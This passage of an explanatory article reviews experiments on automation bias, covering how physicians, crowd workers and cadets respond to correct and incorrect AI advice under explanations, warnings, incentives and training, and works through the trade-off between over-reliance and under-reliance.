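Workers who were required to find the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors than the others. They also made fewer needless changes to correct figures, which roughly made up for the errors they missed. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they spent. The requirement seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

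Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards these results were wrong. With an aid that is usually right, the same requirement might raise accuracy, because it would protect more correct figures from needless changes. It would still be a poor choice for a hospital that mainly wants its doctors to catch the aid's rare mistakes. Requiring a reason for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it would remove the imbalance, but Beck and colleagues did not test this.

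Paying for accuracy did not help either. Half of the workers were offered a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus was small and few could win it, so a larger reward might have more effect, but it could not help workers who didn't understand the rules for deciding which figures counted.

### Explanations on X-rays

Explaining the advice may also reduce errors. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) reused the chest X-rays from their earlier experiment, but this time gave physicians only correct advice. Some of the X-rays had a mark showing where the problem was.

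Internal and emergency physicians were 5.66% more accurate with the marks. Radiologists were 3.41% more accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most radiologists were already right without a mark, so they had little room to improve, and marks seemed to help them more on the hardest case. The marks barely changed either group's confidence. All the advice was correct, so the study shows that marks can help physicians use good advice, but it did not test whether marks help anyone catch bad advice.

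Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University, led a study in which some of the AI's advice was wrong. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. The AI's explanation was either a box around the suspicious area or a set of similar X-rays from earlier patients. The table shows how often the physicians made the right diagnosis.

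| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar X-rays | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Three-quarters of the advice was right, so physicians' average accuracy was about 75.5% with the boxes and 70.5% with the similar X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two explanations was small enough to be due to chance. On these figures, boxes were the better explanation, but physicians still made errors in about three-quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong. They also agreed or disagreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right.

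The physicians had looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, apparently without having to record a diagnosis. Looking first did not prevent most of these errors. The researchers compared the two explanations only with each other, so we can't tell whether physicians would have done better with unexplained advice or with no AI.

### Explanations from a chatbot

To compare several kinds of written explanation, Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

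Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the other two formats were not significant. The ranges in the next table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong.

| Format | Gain over no AI | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
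| Five diagnoses | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists were much more likely to make the same error as GPT-4 when they saw a list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a radiologist may choose the best one on it without considering others. The researchers think step-by-step reasoning works better because radiologists can check it.

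The figures only partly support the second idea. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They agreed with correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% when it was sound. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful. The reasoning may instead have persuaded them to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected, which is still a benefit.

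Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage was no longer significant. In those cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the lists and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference. The experiment therefore can't clearly separate an explanation's effect on radiologists from its effect on GPT-4's answer.

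### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

These results may depend on how much work an explanation saves. If checking the advice takes as long as doing the task from scratch, a busy person has little reason to check. They can ignore the aid and do the task themselves, or accept its answer and save the time. If so, an explanation helps people catch errors only when it makes checking the advice less work than doing the task.

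The cost of checking also has to be low compared with the errors it prevents. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer leads to 40 minutes of extra work. If a check would catch every error, it saves an average of

0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes.

Checking an AI aid's advice can be worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. In medicine, a longer check is often justified because an error can do harm that far outweighs the time needed to correct it. But a doctor with a long queue may check less than would be best, because checking takes the doctor's time while most of the harm from an error falls on the patient.

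Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught far fewer errors when the errors were harder to check. They caught 82% of errors where the suggested figure contained a wrong digit and about 77% where it came from the wrong year or category in the table. They could find both kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions to count.

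A box on an X-ray makes it easy for a radiologist to inspect the marked spot, but confirming that nothing is wrong elsewhere still requires reading the whole image. A list of the facts that raised a bail score doesn't let a judge check whether the defendant will return to court, which may be why such lists made no significant difference in Green and Chen's experiment. In contrast, the loan evaluators Wang and colleagues studied could see when an algorithm's reasons contradicted its recommendation, and showing the reasons improved their overrides.

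But an easy check doesn't help if people don't make it. In Buçinca's experiment, whenever the AI was wrong, its list left out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but when the advice appeared immediately, they chose the right ingredient in only 8% of these meals. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent. The presence of an explanation may itself make the AI seem more competent.

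The argument also applies only to catching errors. Marks helped the physicians in Gaube's 2023 study even though all the advice was correct, perhaps because the marks made it easier to understand.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning about a particular answer could help people decide whether it is worth checking. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six patients from written descriptions and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

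Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a separate accuracy rating with a coloured light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models made by different companies. The trial's registration names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and sets out the rule for the colours:

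- Red means that the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above this level but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models gave 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT is usually 90% accurate. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 98% and 96% average 98%, but the light is still orange. Under this rule, many correct recommendations could carry a mild warning.

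Physicians who saw the reminder and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped on these cases, but the interval is wide, so the benefit could be as small as one or two points or as large as 13.

The trial's abstract gives one result for all six cases and no separate figure for the three with correct advice. Since half of the recommendations had errors, 7.6 is the average of the changes on flawed and correct advice, so the two changes must add up to 15.2 points. The table shows what three possible changes on correct advice would imply for flawed advice, and how the same warnings would then perform if only one recommendation in ten were flawed.

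| Change on correct advice | Change on flawed advice | Overall, half flawed | Overall, one in ten flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 points | +10.2 points | +7.6 points | +5.5 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| −5.0 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

A high rating might persuade physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, but an orange light might make them doubt good advice. A hospital would need to know how the warnings affect physicians' response to good advice before using them with a chatbot that is usually right.

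The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the general reminder and how much from the ratings, which gave physicians a second opinion on each recommendation. The ratings may work less well on a chatbot's own errors than on planted ones. GPT-5.1 could give a planted error a low rating but might rate its own mistake highly. The other two models could still give that mistake a low rating, unless they made it too.

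In Buçinca's experiment, two groups saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. One group was also shown the AI's confidence when that confidence was low, but it did not perform significantly better than the other. A confidence signal can reduce errors only if it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones and people act on it.

### Training and background

Training could teach people when to doubt an aid, but the trained physicians in Qazi's first chatbot trial still scored lower when the advice contained errors.

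*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

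The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The table shows each outcome as a share of all rounds analysed.

| Outcome | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice was much more common than accepting wrong advice, and that cadets were less prone only to accepting wrong advice. But the figures for rejecting correct advice are probably far too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 easier rounds had advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

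The researchers counted 229 rejections of correct advice, but the AI was right in only about 258 of the 516 rounds. To reject correct advice that often, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in nearly 90% of those 258 rounds, which is very unlikely because they had been right 77% of the time during practice. Most of the 229 were probably cases where the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often people rejected good advice.

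The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more credible. In a separate analysis of rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, and cadets still followed its advice less often than the public (in an estimated 8.3% of rounds compared with 18.2%). Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the source had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The public hardly responded to this difference.

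These results fit the idea that training helps people respond to evidence about an aid's quality. However, people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides training. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. A much better test would be a trial that gave randomly chosen cadets the training earlier than others.

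People's attitudes to AI may matter as well as their training. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers a week before the task and found that those with more negative views of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more needless changes. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which gave suspicious workers an advantage. The same workers might have done worse than their colleagues with an aid that was right 95% of the time.

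### Counting both kinds of error

A remedy can make people more selective about which advice they follow, or it can make them reject advice more often whether it is right or wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these effects in a study that uses only wrong advice, because both reduce the errors measured.

Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its users follow 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. For simplicity, assume that everyone who rejects right advice makes an error and everyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. The table compares two remedies. A general warning makes people follow both right and wrong advice a fifth less often. A more selective remedy reduces the share of right advice they follow to 89% and the share of wrong advice to 40%.

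| Remedy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| General warning | 252 | 48 | 300 |
| Selective remedy | 99 | 40 | 139 |

The general warning prevents 12 errors of over-reliance and causes 162 of under-reliance. It would be worth using only if following wrong advice did more than 13.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That might be true of an aid whose wrong advice can kill and whose right advice saves only a little time. An institution can't make the comparison unless it measures both kinds of error.
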